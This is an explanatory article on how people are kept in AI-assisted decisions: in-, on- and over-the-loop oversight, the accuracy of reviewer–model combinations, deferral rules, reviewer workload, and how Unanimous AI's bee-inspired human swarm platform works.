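# Human-in-the-loop design and human swarms: how people are kept in AI decisions, and whether it helps

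## What it means to keep a person in an AI decision

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices use versions of it in the belief that a person can catch the software's mistakes. A human swarm is a newer, related arrangement in which a networked group reaches one answer in real time, while each member sees and reacts to the group's movement. Whether either arrangement leads to better decisions depends a good deal on what it is compared with.

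*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a head scan in an emergency department to set out a framework for human oversight. An AI tool analyses the CT image, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist views the marked image and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance over time. The hospital could describe all three people as humans in the loop, though they do quite different jobs.

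### In, on and over the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system's decision cannot take effect until that person acts. A radiologist who must sign the report before anyone treats the patient is in the loop. So is the official in an example from datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal: software reads an application for social benefits, checks it against other records and drafts a resolution, and an employee decides and signs. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene, as when a bank's software blocks suspicious transactions and an analyst can reverse a block. Someone *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and limits, then reviews results in aggregate without looking at most single cases. (The Spanish portal has a close equivalent, "human in command".)

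Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by their causal role. No decision is made without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop can redirect a process that runs anyway. They point to a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then goes ahead. The two levels are adjacent on the scale, but if the human has fallen asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 and carries out its suggestion at level 6.

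By the same reasoning, a person whose sign-off is mandatory counts as "in the loop", however routine the signing has become. This offers little reassurance, because the sign-off step can work as designed even if the person reviews nothing. Baum and Laux accept this, and treat effective oversight as a further requirement that calls for a person with the preparation and capacity to intervene.

A single machine can also combine these arrangements. In their example of a self-driving car, the human must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may override the car's choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand, which is close to being over the loop. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which of the car's decisions is meant.

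Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list the usual problem with each position: people who approve every case start rubber-stamping as the cases pile up, people who monitor the system become less vigilant, and people who review aggregate results catch harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the positions according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

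The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because different fields have used it for different jobs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's labels or feedback help to train the model. These jobs call for different skills. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three now fall to the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps and uses tools with little human direction. A user who clicks "approve" is guarding against accidents and granting permission, and may also be producing training data.

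### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that keeping a person in the decision may not work, long before current AI. *Ironies of Automation* is about process plants and flight decks. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

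Operators need skill to take over a process, and they lose it without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions. After months of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot the target and make the process swing around it, unable to tell whether the plant or their own control is at fault. An operator who must step in suddenly also has no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than average, but lack of practice has left them with less.

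Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have no clear standard for judging the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

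This argument rests on earlier studies and observation, not a new experiment, and it does not apply equally to every AI system. A radiologist who reads each scan in full, with the tool's marks beside it, still practises reading scans. The argument applies most strongly to the person *on* the loop, and to a reviewer in the loop who has stopped doing the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents, and they describe the evidence there as still emerging. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If the same holds for AI, studies of reviewers who trained without it will overstate how well their successors can do the job.

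### Swarms of people, and the charge of humanwashing

Human swarms are instead built on the idea that people should supply the intelligence and software should connect them. In biology, swarm intelligence is the ability of a leaderless group of animals to make decisions that no member could make alone, by constantly reacting to one another. The standard example is a honeybee colony choosing a new home. Scouts search some 30 square miles and return with dozens of candidate sites. Each scout signals for a site with body vibrations, known as a "waggle dance". The signals compete, and the colony decides when enough scouts support one site. Rosenberg (2016), writing from Unanimous A.I., which sells swarm software, cites the biologist Thomas Seeley's finding that bees choose the best site more than 80% of the time. He also cites Seeley's comparison of swarms to brains, in which many simple units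 weigh noisy evidence in parallel, both supporting their own options and suppressing rival ones.

Because people cannot waggle-dance, Rosenberg's platform had its members jointly pull a shared object on the screen and adjust as it moved. The bee comparison is a reason to try this but weak evidence that it works, since each scout has inspected a site, whereas the members of an online group may all have read the same wrong article. Rosenberg adds that groups using the platform outperformed votes and polls in pilot tests, but he gives no figures there.

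His title calls the method "a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I." That is true in the causal sense, because no answer comes out if nobody pulls. But any single member can usually leave without stopping the process, so the necessary "human" is the group. The software also has no answer of its own for the group to approve or reject. A swarm therefore has almost nothing in common with a radiologist checking a model, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

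In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather not use the word "loop" for deployed decision systems. Humanwashing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", is when commentators and vendors call a system "human in the loop" to make it sound safe, without showing what the human does. The paper cites early drawings of remotely operated machines, which contain a real loop. Sensors send signals to a controller, the controller sends commands back to the motors, and a person can join that circuit. A decision on a benefit claim has no such return path. The everyday meaning of the phrase adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues accept the word for systems that go on learning from human feedback, but point out that those loops exist to teach the model and provide no oversight.

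The objection is strong against the label but weaker against the arrangements it describes. Baum and Laux also think the spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals, yet they draw a usable distinction from it. No definition can show that the person changes the outcome, and Wilson and colleagues are right to ask for evidence of this whenever the phrase is used. Their paper is not about swarms, but swarm vendors should provide the same kind of evidence.

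### What the person is for

"Better" can mean several things, and a person may improve decisions by one measure while making them worse by another. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Safety concerns harm, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A radiologist who raises ten false alarms and catches one fatal bleed has lowered accuracy but probably improved safety.

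Fairness concerns how errors are distributed across groups, which a reviewer can rarely see in a single file. Having a person make the decision does not guarantee fairness. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparity.

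Accountability requires somebody who can answer for the decision. Under one philosophical test that Darapaneni and colleagues discuss, that person must have understood the system and been able to influence it. A manager who signs off with neither understanding nor influence does not qualify. Wilson and colleagues quote a harsher view from the scholar Ben Green, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Legitimacy, by contrast, depends on whether the public will accept the system. Bainbridge observed that people would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Adding a reviewer can secure that acceptance without improving anything, which is one reason organizations might benefit from humanwashing.

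*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines the two standard tests for accuracy. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI is more accurate than the person alone (T > H). *Synergy* means that the two together are more accurate than either alone (T > H and T > A). Here H is the person's accuracy alone, A is the AI's alone, and T is their accuracy together. The figures below are invented.

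| Clinic | Radiologist alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Together (T) | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70% | 75% | 80% | Yes, +10 points | Yes, +5 points |
| South | 70% | 85% | 80% | Yes, +10 points | No, −5 points |
| East | 82% | 70% | 78% | No, −4 points | No, −4 points |

Radiologists at North and South are equally accurate on their own, and their joint results with the AI are also the same. South could truthfully say that AI had improved its radiologists' accuracy by ten points, but its patients would have received more correct diagnoses from the AI alone. For example, if South's radiologists overturned nine of the AI's outputs in 100 scans, correcting two errors and introducing seven, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 85 to 80.

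When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass the augmentation test by copying its output every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore raises the question of why, law and ethics aside, a person should be involved at all. Vaccaro and colleagues defend augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. In the experiments they pooled, human-AI combinations on average outperformed people alone but did not outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone.

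At East, the radiologists and the AI together score four points lower than the radiologists alone but eight points higher than the AI alone, a pattern that both tests miss. A claim about *oversight* is a claim that T exceeds A, so a study can support it only if it measures how the AI performs alone.

A single percentage also doesn't show which mistakes a reader makes. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports both for MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that compared AI-supported breast screening with standard double reading. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. If those count as misses, readers caught 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, which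 gives the reported sensitivity of 80.5%. Standard reading reached 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms among healthy women.

Overall accuracy would have been a nearly useless measure here. About 992 of every 1,000 women had no cancer, so a reader who cleared everyone would miss every tumour and still be 99.2% accurate, slightly above the AI-supported readers' roughly 98.4%.

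*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. A formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error by passing over a visible bleed because the head-scan tool marked nothing, and a commission error by diagnosing a bleed against the other evidence because the tool marked a harmless spot. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, warns that rapid reading makes omission errors more likely.

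Frequent agreement with an AI tool doesn't by itself prove bias. A radiologist who accepts 98% of a tool's outputs may be accepting them without thinking, or the tool may be right 98% of the time. Only the cases where the tool is wrong can show which is true. Radiologists can also rely on a tool too little, as those in the South clinic did when they lost accuracy by overturning the AI too often.

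Some kinds of evidence can settle more of this than others. Theory can establish which results are possible under stated assumptions, but not how common they are. Controlled experiments can measure H, A and T on cases with known answers, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble practice. Field trials measure real outcomes but often lack an AI-alone arm. Administrative and usage records can cover thousands of overrides, but they usually don't show which were right. An inquiry can reconstruct one failure in detail, but it starts from a case that went wrong. Legal texts set out what people must do, and surveys record what people say they do or believe. Sánchez reserves the grade "demonstrated" for claims backed by at least one randomised or prospective study with a suitable comparator, and applies it only to the setting studied. For human swarms,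 it also matters who produced the evidence, because much of it comes from the company that sells them.

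## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a model, and what theory predicts

An organisation that gives a decision to both a person and a model has to settle which one assesses each case first and what happens when their answers differ. Most arrangements with one person and one model follow one of these five designs.

| Design | What the person sees | When | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|
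| Review of every output | Every case, with the model's answer beside it | Before the decision takes effect | Can replace any answer |
| Person first, then model | Every case without the model's answer, then with it | Before the decision takes effect | Makes the final decision on every case |
| Model as second reader | Every case; the model's answer only where the two differ | Before the decision takes effect | Can reject the model's objection |
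| Deferral | Only the cases that the model passes on | Before those decisions take effect | Decides those cases, has no say in the rest |
| Appeals only | Only the cases that somebody contests | After the decision has taken effect | Can reverse a contested decision |

Reviewing every output ensures that no answer takes effect unseen, but it demands steady attention to a long run of mostly correct answers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of three domain experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often still tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selecting certain cases to check, such as borderline grades. This is a small group's account of how the work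 felt, but it suggests that reviewers may end up working differently from how the design intends.

A button that overturns the model is also only part of the power to override. Faas and colleagues take four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues. The button meets the first by giving the person the means to intervene, but the person still needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue undermines) and the motivation to do the job properly.

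The person can judge first. A radiologist, for example, records a diagnosis from the unmarked scan, then sees the software's output and keeps or revises the diagnosis. This protects the first judgement from the model's influence, but it saves no labour, since the radiologist does the whole job on every case. Once the true diagnoses are known, the hospital can test for synergy by comparing the accuracy of the radiologist, the model and the two together on the same scans.

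A model that serves as second reader examines the scan separately and flags the case only if its result differs from the radiologist's. The case then goes back to the radiologist or to a third reader. Every false alarm from the model makes extra work, so the design saves labour only where the model replaces a second human reader, as it can in breast screening. If the radiologist and the model both miss a bleed, the case gets no further review.

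Under deferral, the model decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of online platforms, where an algorithm filters out inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a similar arrangement for clinical trials, in which software would process most reports of non-serious side effects and flag those with coding discrepancies or doubts about seriousness or cause. They call this "human-on-the-loop", but for flagged reports the person is *in* the loop, because nothing happens until they act. If the software is confident but wrong about a report it doesn't flag, a person may never see the error.

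A person who handles only appeals sees the most skewed sample. Suppose software decides benefit claims and an official reopens a file only when the claimant objects. Nobody objects to a wrongful approval, and some people who are wrongly refused will not know they can appeal. The official can therefore handle every appeal well and still have little idea how often the software is wrong.

### When reviewing every output helps

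For yes/no decisions, the effect of review comes down to a short formula. Let e be the model's error rate. The reviewer corrects a share c of the model's errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers. Corrections add e·c to accuracy and spoiled answers take away (1 − e)·w, so the net gain over the model alone is

e·c − (1 − e)·w

Overturning a wrong yes/no answer always produces the right one. But with more than two possible answers, c must count only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer.

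For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 decisions from each of two models, correcting half of the errors (c = 0.5) and changing 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones (w = 0.05).

| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong answers after review | 95 | 59 |
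| Net gain in accuracy | +0.5 points | −3.9 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. The better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so the same habits that helped slightly with the weaker model almost triple the number of wrong decisions. Review has no net effect on the number of wrong decisions when the model's error rate is e = w/(c + w), or about 9.1% for this reviewer.

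Even a reviewer who corrected all 20 of the better model's errors would do net harm, because they would still change 49 correct answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer still corrected half the errors, the share of correct answers they changed to wrong ones would have to fall from 5% to about 1% before review stopped doing harm. So when a model is already accurate, preventing bad overrides matters more than encouraging good ones.

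The formula weights all errors equally. Reviewing the 2% model would be worthwhile for safety only if each corrected error mattered about five times as much as each new one.

If a reviewer ignores the model and decides every case alone, with error rate h, the formula gives a net gain of e − h. This is negative when the reviewer is less accurate than the model. A less accurate reviewer can improve on the model only by knowing when to override it.

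In practice, c and w will change as the model improves. The remaining errors may be ones people also find hard, which lowers c. Reviewers may also come to trust the model and override it less, which lowers both c and w. The formula cannot predict which change will be larger, but controlled experiments can measure both. A reviewer's record with an older model may be a poor guide to how well they will review a newer one.

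### Chow's rule

The organisation can also limit the damage by sending the reviewer fewer cases, provided it can identify those where the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a rule picks out 100 of the 1,000 cases, and those 100 contain 16 of the better model's 20 errors. The same reviewer would correct 8 of those errors and spoil about 4 of the 84 correct answers, for a net gain of about 4 correct decisions instead of a loss of 39.

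The standard rule for when a model should decline to answer is Chow's rule, which comes from research on automatic character recognition that began in the 1950s. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the general version. A wrong answer incurs a loss, and declining to answer incurs a fixed loss. To minimise the total expected loss, the system should decline whenever its best answer has a higher expected loss than declining.

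For a yes/no decision, this produces two thresholds. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case to a person carries a penalty of t. The model answers yes if its probability of "yes" is above 1 − t, answers no if it is below t, and otherwise passes the case to the person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through t = 0.2, for which the model answers yes above 80% and no below 20%. The paper points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. Once the probability is known to be above 80%, the answer is yes whether it is 88% or 96%.

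When the case goes to a person, the price has two parts: the chance h that the person gets it wrong, and the cost k of asking. The model should therefore pass on a case when

model's expected error > h + k

For example, if the person is wrong 10% of the time and ten reviews cost as much as one error, then h and k are both 0.1 and t is 0.2. A case with a 70% probability of "yes" goes to the person, because the model's 30% chance of being wrong is higher than t. If the person were wrong 35% of the time, t would rise to 0.45, and the model would hand over only the cases between 45% and 55%. If t were 0.5 or more, the model would hand over nothing, because its better guess on a yes/no question has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

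The rule relies on the model's probabilities being accurate near the thresholds. An overconfident model, which gives 95% to answers that are right 75% of the time, will decide cases it should have passed to a person, and no person will see the mistakes it makes on them.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule also treats the person as equally accurate on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give an example of the problem this causes in skin cancer diagnosis. A model is poor at recognising melanomas that have no pigment, so it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, passing them on gives lower accuracy than letting the model answer, even though the model's uncertainty was justified.

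Their alternative, *learning to defer*, replaces the fixed price with the person's actual performance on each case. In simplified notation, with s = 1 if the model passes a case on and s = 0 if it answers, training looks for the lowest total of

(1 − s)·(model's loss) + s·(person's loss + k)

over all the training cases. Loss is a measure of how wrong an answer was. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, this gives the same objective as rejection with a fixed price. The older approach is therefore a special case, in which the person has no strengths or weaknesses.

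They tested the method on real data with simulated decision-makers. One test used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. A second neural network played the human and was given a fact the model lacked, which was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To make this simulated human inconsistent, they flipped 30% of its answers for defendants younger than average. It was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best mixture of the two did better than either alone. The model had learned to hand over more of the older defendants' cases, on which the simulated human was still reliable.

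Mozannar and Sontag derive the ideal rule for this setting when all errors are equally bad. The model should pass a case to the person when, given the model's input, the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The rule can also include a penalty for asking the person, which may differ from case to case.

They also show why the model and the deferral rule should learn together. Suppose a simple model can learn to diagnose either of two groups of patients well, but not both, and the doctor never errs on the larger group. Training the model alone will optimize its average performance over both groups and leave it poor at each. Training it with the deferral rule can fit it to the smaller group, because the doctor will handle the larger one. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat a method that trained the parts separately by 6.4 percentage points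 on average.

Their training method adds "pass to the expert" as an extra answer, so a model that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output. Training rewards the correct category for each image, and also rewards the eleventh output if the expert labelled that image correctly. A further setting controls how much weight the correct category gets on those images.

Whether a model learns to defer depends partly on how it is trained. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the earlier method of Madras and colleagues does not let the model adapt to the expert. When they extended its loss function to ten image categories, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images went towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so answering always seemed better than deferring.

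Their most realistic image test used labels from fifty crowdworkers per image to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time. Separate training gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than the person alone. Joint training reached 96.3%, but the model classified only about 52% of the images and left the rest to the person. According to the paper, a fully tuned network of the same kind can score 96.2% on this image collection without a person. The result is good evidence that joint training works better than separate training, but weak evidence that the person was worth including.

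A person and a model together can also be less fair than either alone. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the model alone and 3 points for a simulated expert designed to be even-handed. When separately trained parts decided whether the model or the expert should handle each tweet, the gap grew to 44.9 points, about twice the model's gap.

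### When two judges beat the better one

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work: the person takes over when the AI fails, the person detects the AI's errors, or the two achieve synergy, which much of the theoretical literature calls *complementarity*. Synergy requires the person and the AI to be wrong on different cases, and some way to tell which of them to trust on each case.

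An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a person and a model each get 10% of yes/no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of cases and disagree on 18%. Always believing the right one when they disagree would cut the error rate to 1%, while choosing by coin toss would leave it at 10%. If their errors mostly coincide, so that both are wrong on 8% of cases and they disagree on only 4%, even someone who always knew which one to believe would be wrong on 8%.

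*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured error correlation. In the study, 145 people classified 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition models classified the same photographs, and software then combined the judgements in pairs. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models.

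Steyvers and colleagues use an unusual definition of "complementarity", in which a person paired with a model has to outperform both two people and two models. This definition helps in deciding whether a second judge should be a person or a model. They found that a model could be the better partner for a person even when it was less accurate than a second person would be. But this held only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy, outside which whichever partner was much less accurate had little to add. They calculated that some limit would remain even if the errors of people and models were completely uncorrelated.

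Confidence ratings helped software pick the right label. On the most distorted photographs, software that had only the two chosen labels was right 63.6% of the time. Adding people's three-level confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, a large gain from asking one extra question. The participants never saw a model's answer, though, so the result applies best to designs in which the person judges independently and software combines the answers. It doesn't measure how well people would weigh a model's advice themselves.

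Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study that step mathematically. They divide cases into types and give the person and the model an average loss on each. When the person uses the model, their loss falls between the two, depending on how much weight they give their own judgement. In the main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and loss is the number of grades between their answer and the correct one. The cases are split evenly between two types.

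| | Doctor alone | Model alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor using model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The doctor is worse than the model on average but much better on type 2, and mostly knows it. Together they beat the model alone. Suppose the averages and weights stay the same but the strengths are less pronounced, with losses on types 1 and 2 of 1.0 and 0.5 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the model. The combined loss is then 0.53, which is worse than the model alone. If the doctor also trusts the wrong judge on each type, the loss rises to 0.79, which is worse than either alone.

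Donahue and colleagues derive an exact condition for beating both judges when the model is better on average:

(person's average loss − model's average loss) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight on the person, d)

Here d is how much harder than usual a case is for the model, minus how much harder than usual it is for the person. The covariance is high when the person relies on their own judgement in the cases that suit them. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the combination improves on the model alone by 0.05. In the version with less pronounced strengths, the right side is only 0.10, so the combination does worse than the model alone.

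Complementarity is impossible if one judge is at least as good as the other on every type of case, so people can't add accuracy to a model that has become better than them on every type. It is also impossible if the person gives the model the same weight every time. Low correlation between the judges' errors helps but isn't strictly necessary. In another of the paper's examples, both judges do worse on type 1, yet the combination still beats them because the doctor is nearly perfect on type 2 (a loss of 0.02, against the model's 0.47).

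Combining the two judges also raises a fairness problem. If the combination beats both the person and the model overall, at least one type of case must do no better than it did with the person alone. In the table this is type 2, where the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If every type benefited from the model, the model would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the combination could not beat the model. The paper's introduction describes the affected group as doing "worse", which is slightly stronger than the proof, because a doctor who relied entirely on their own judgement for type 2 would leave those patients' results unchanged. Even then, if the types correspond to groups of people, somebody has to explain why one group gains nothing.

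All of this assumes that on any given type of case the combination can't be better than the better judge or worse than the worse one. That is reasonable for a choice between two answers, but it fails for numerical estimates. If one judge guesses 8, the other guesses 12 and the truth is 10, a plain average beats both. So the result about fixed weights doesn't count against averaging forecasts, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The assumption also leaves out cases where a radiologist finds a bleed only because the tool marked the wrong place and prompted a second look.

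### Reviewers who are busy or tired

Most of this theory assumes that the model can pass any number of cases to a person without slowing that person down. A set of papers from 2026 drops that assumption. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI systems, treats the cases passed to people as a queue. If five reviewers each handle 12 cases an hour, they can clear 60 between them. If a model makes 1,000 decisions an hour and passes on 5% of them, 50 cases arrive each hour and the reviewers are busy 83% of the time. At 7%, 70 cases arrive, and the backlog keeps growing by 10 every hour. A small change to the deferral rule can make the safeguard unworkable, so the organisation has to set the rule and the staffing together.

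A queue can also be too slow even if it doesn't keep growing. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the organisation must add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that type of action. If it does none of these, the system refuses any case that nobody can review in time. Refusal is a sensible default for a suspicious payment but a poor one for a benefit claim, where wrongful refusal is the harm the review was meant to prevent.

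*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who check AI drafts. Time spent on one draft delays every other task in the queue, and this delay is part of the cost of asking, k. When the queue is busy, k rises, so fewer drafts are worth checking and each should get less time. A reviewer who skims during a busy week may be making the best use of limited time, even if the skimming would look negligent to someone who saw only one file.

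Tiredness makes the problem worse, because each request from the model wears the reviewer down. In an invented example, again with 1,000 cases but now with 50 errors, a rule selects 100 cases that contain 30 of the errors. A fresh reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in those 100 cases corrects 24. If the same person has to review all 1,000 and catches only 30%, they correct 15, not counting any correct answers they change to wrong ones. More review can therefore mean fewer corrections. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this pattern in a study of AI agents, where safety was highest when the agents passed some, but not all, decisions to a human.

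Researchers have begun to account for fatigue when deciding which cases a model should defer to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose performance falls as the workload grows, so the decision to defer a case depends partly on how much the person has already done. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), however, models the human backlog in detail but still assumes reviewers' work is perfect and constant, and leaves fatigue to future research.

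It is harder to relax the assumption that a person's error rate stays the same under a deferral rule, because the rule changes the work they do. A radiologist who once read a normal mix of scans now gets only the difficult ones, so an error rate measured on the old mix no longer applies. Over time the radiologist may also lose practice on ordinary scans, as Bainbridge warned. The experiments by Madras and colleagues and by Mozannar and Sontag could not detect either effect, because they used simulated experts whose skill did not depend on which cases they received.

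Learning to defer also needs past cases for which both the person's answer and the right answer are known. Hospitals can sometimes get the right answer from a later scan or biopsy. A bank that refused a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a welfare office may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals. In such settings the training data often records what earlier officials decided instead of what was correct. A rule trained on that data will rate the person as reliable wherever they agree with their predecessors, including in cases where both are wrong.

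## How human swarm systems work

In a human swarm, a group produces the answer together, and software combines what the members do while they are still making up their minds. The arrangements described so far instead give one person and one model separate parts in a decision. The systems described below all come from the company Unanimous AI, whose founder, Louis Rosenberg, modelled the original version on honeybees.

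### How bees choose a nest

A bee colony can pick a good nest site even though very few of its bees could compare the possible sites. Most bees never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The better a scout judges its site to be, the more intensely it dances, and more intense dances draw more scouts to the site.

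A scout that favours one site may also give stop signals to scouts dancing for a rival site. After several such signals, a dancing scout drops its commitment, and others can recruit it again. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) call this process cross-inhibition in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. The quorum is the number of committed bees needed for a decision.

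*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives an equation for how support for site i changes:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of bees committed to site i, and xᵤ is the share still uncommitted. From left to right, the terms cover bees that find the site themselves, bees that give up on it, bees that other scouts recruit to it, and bees that lose their commitment because of stop signals.

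Suppose two sites, A and B, are equally good, with 45% of scouts committed to A and 35% to B. Stop signals detach the same number of scouts from each side, because both losses depend on the product 0.45 × 0.35. But recruiters win over the freed bees in proportion to each side's support, so A gains 45 bees for every 35 that join B, and its lead grows. Without stop signals, every scout might commit to one site or the other, leaving nobody to recruit and neither site with a quorum.

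### The puck and the magnets

Rosenberg's platform, first called UNU and later Swarm, replaces the dance with a puck on a shared screen. The possible answers surround the puck, and each person uses a virtual magnet to pull it towards one of them. In one of Rosenberg's examples, 90 people chose among six answers when asked what Congress's top priority should be.

The software treats the puck as an object with mass, damping and friction. Rosenberg gives no equation of motion, but a simplified one would be

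m·dv/dt = Σ wᵢFᵢ − b·v − f

where m is the puck's mass, v is its velocity, Fᵢ is the pull from person i, and wᵢ is the weight that the software gives to that pull. Damping (b·v) resists fast movement, and friction (f) resists any movement. The mass makes the puck slow to respond, so one person's brief tug has little effect and the others have time to react.

In a swarm, each person pulls continuously and can change their pull at any moment, whereas a vote records a single choice once. Two equal pulls in opposite directions cancel out, so supporting one answer also means resisting another. Rosenberg presents this as the human counterpart of cross-inhibition.

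However, the resistance is uneven. If six answers are evenly spaced around the puck, a pull towards one of them acts at full strength against the answer directly opposite and at half strength against the two answers beside that one. It also acts at half strength in favour of the two answers next to the one being pulled towards. That makes sense on a rating scale, where neighbouring answers are similar. With a list of unrelated options, the layout of the screen could affect which one wins.

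An opposing pull slows the puck, but unlike a bee that receives a stop signal, a person keeps their opinion unless they choose to change it. In *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer studied how often people change their opinions. Ten groups of just over 20 people rated the importance of 25 school subjects from 1 to 5, first in a survey and then as a swarm. Everyone could see the others' magnets. A magnet pulled hardest near the puck's rim, so anyone who stopped adjusting theirs lost influence as the puck moved.

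The swarms took 18.8 seconds per question on average. Members spent about 80% of that time pulling for their first choice, and 44% switched at least once. Those who switched usually moved to a nearby answer, toward the group's median. Ratings were generally higher in the swarms than in the survey. After correcting for this, the two methods still gave significantly different results on 11 of the 25 subjects.

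People's first pulls were close to their survey answers, so Willcox and colleagues attribute the later changes to interaction rather than the puck interface. That is plausible, but no comparison group spent the same time reconsidering alone. The question of how important algebra is also has no correct answer, so the study shows that swarming changes people's answers but not that it improves them.

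### What outsiders can check

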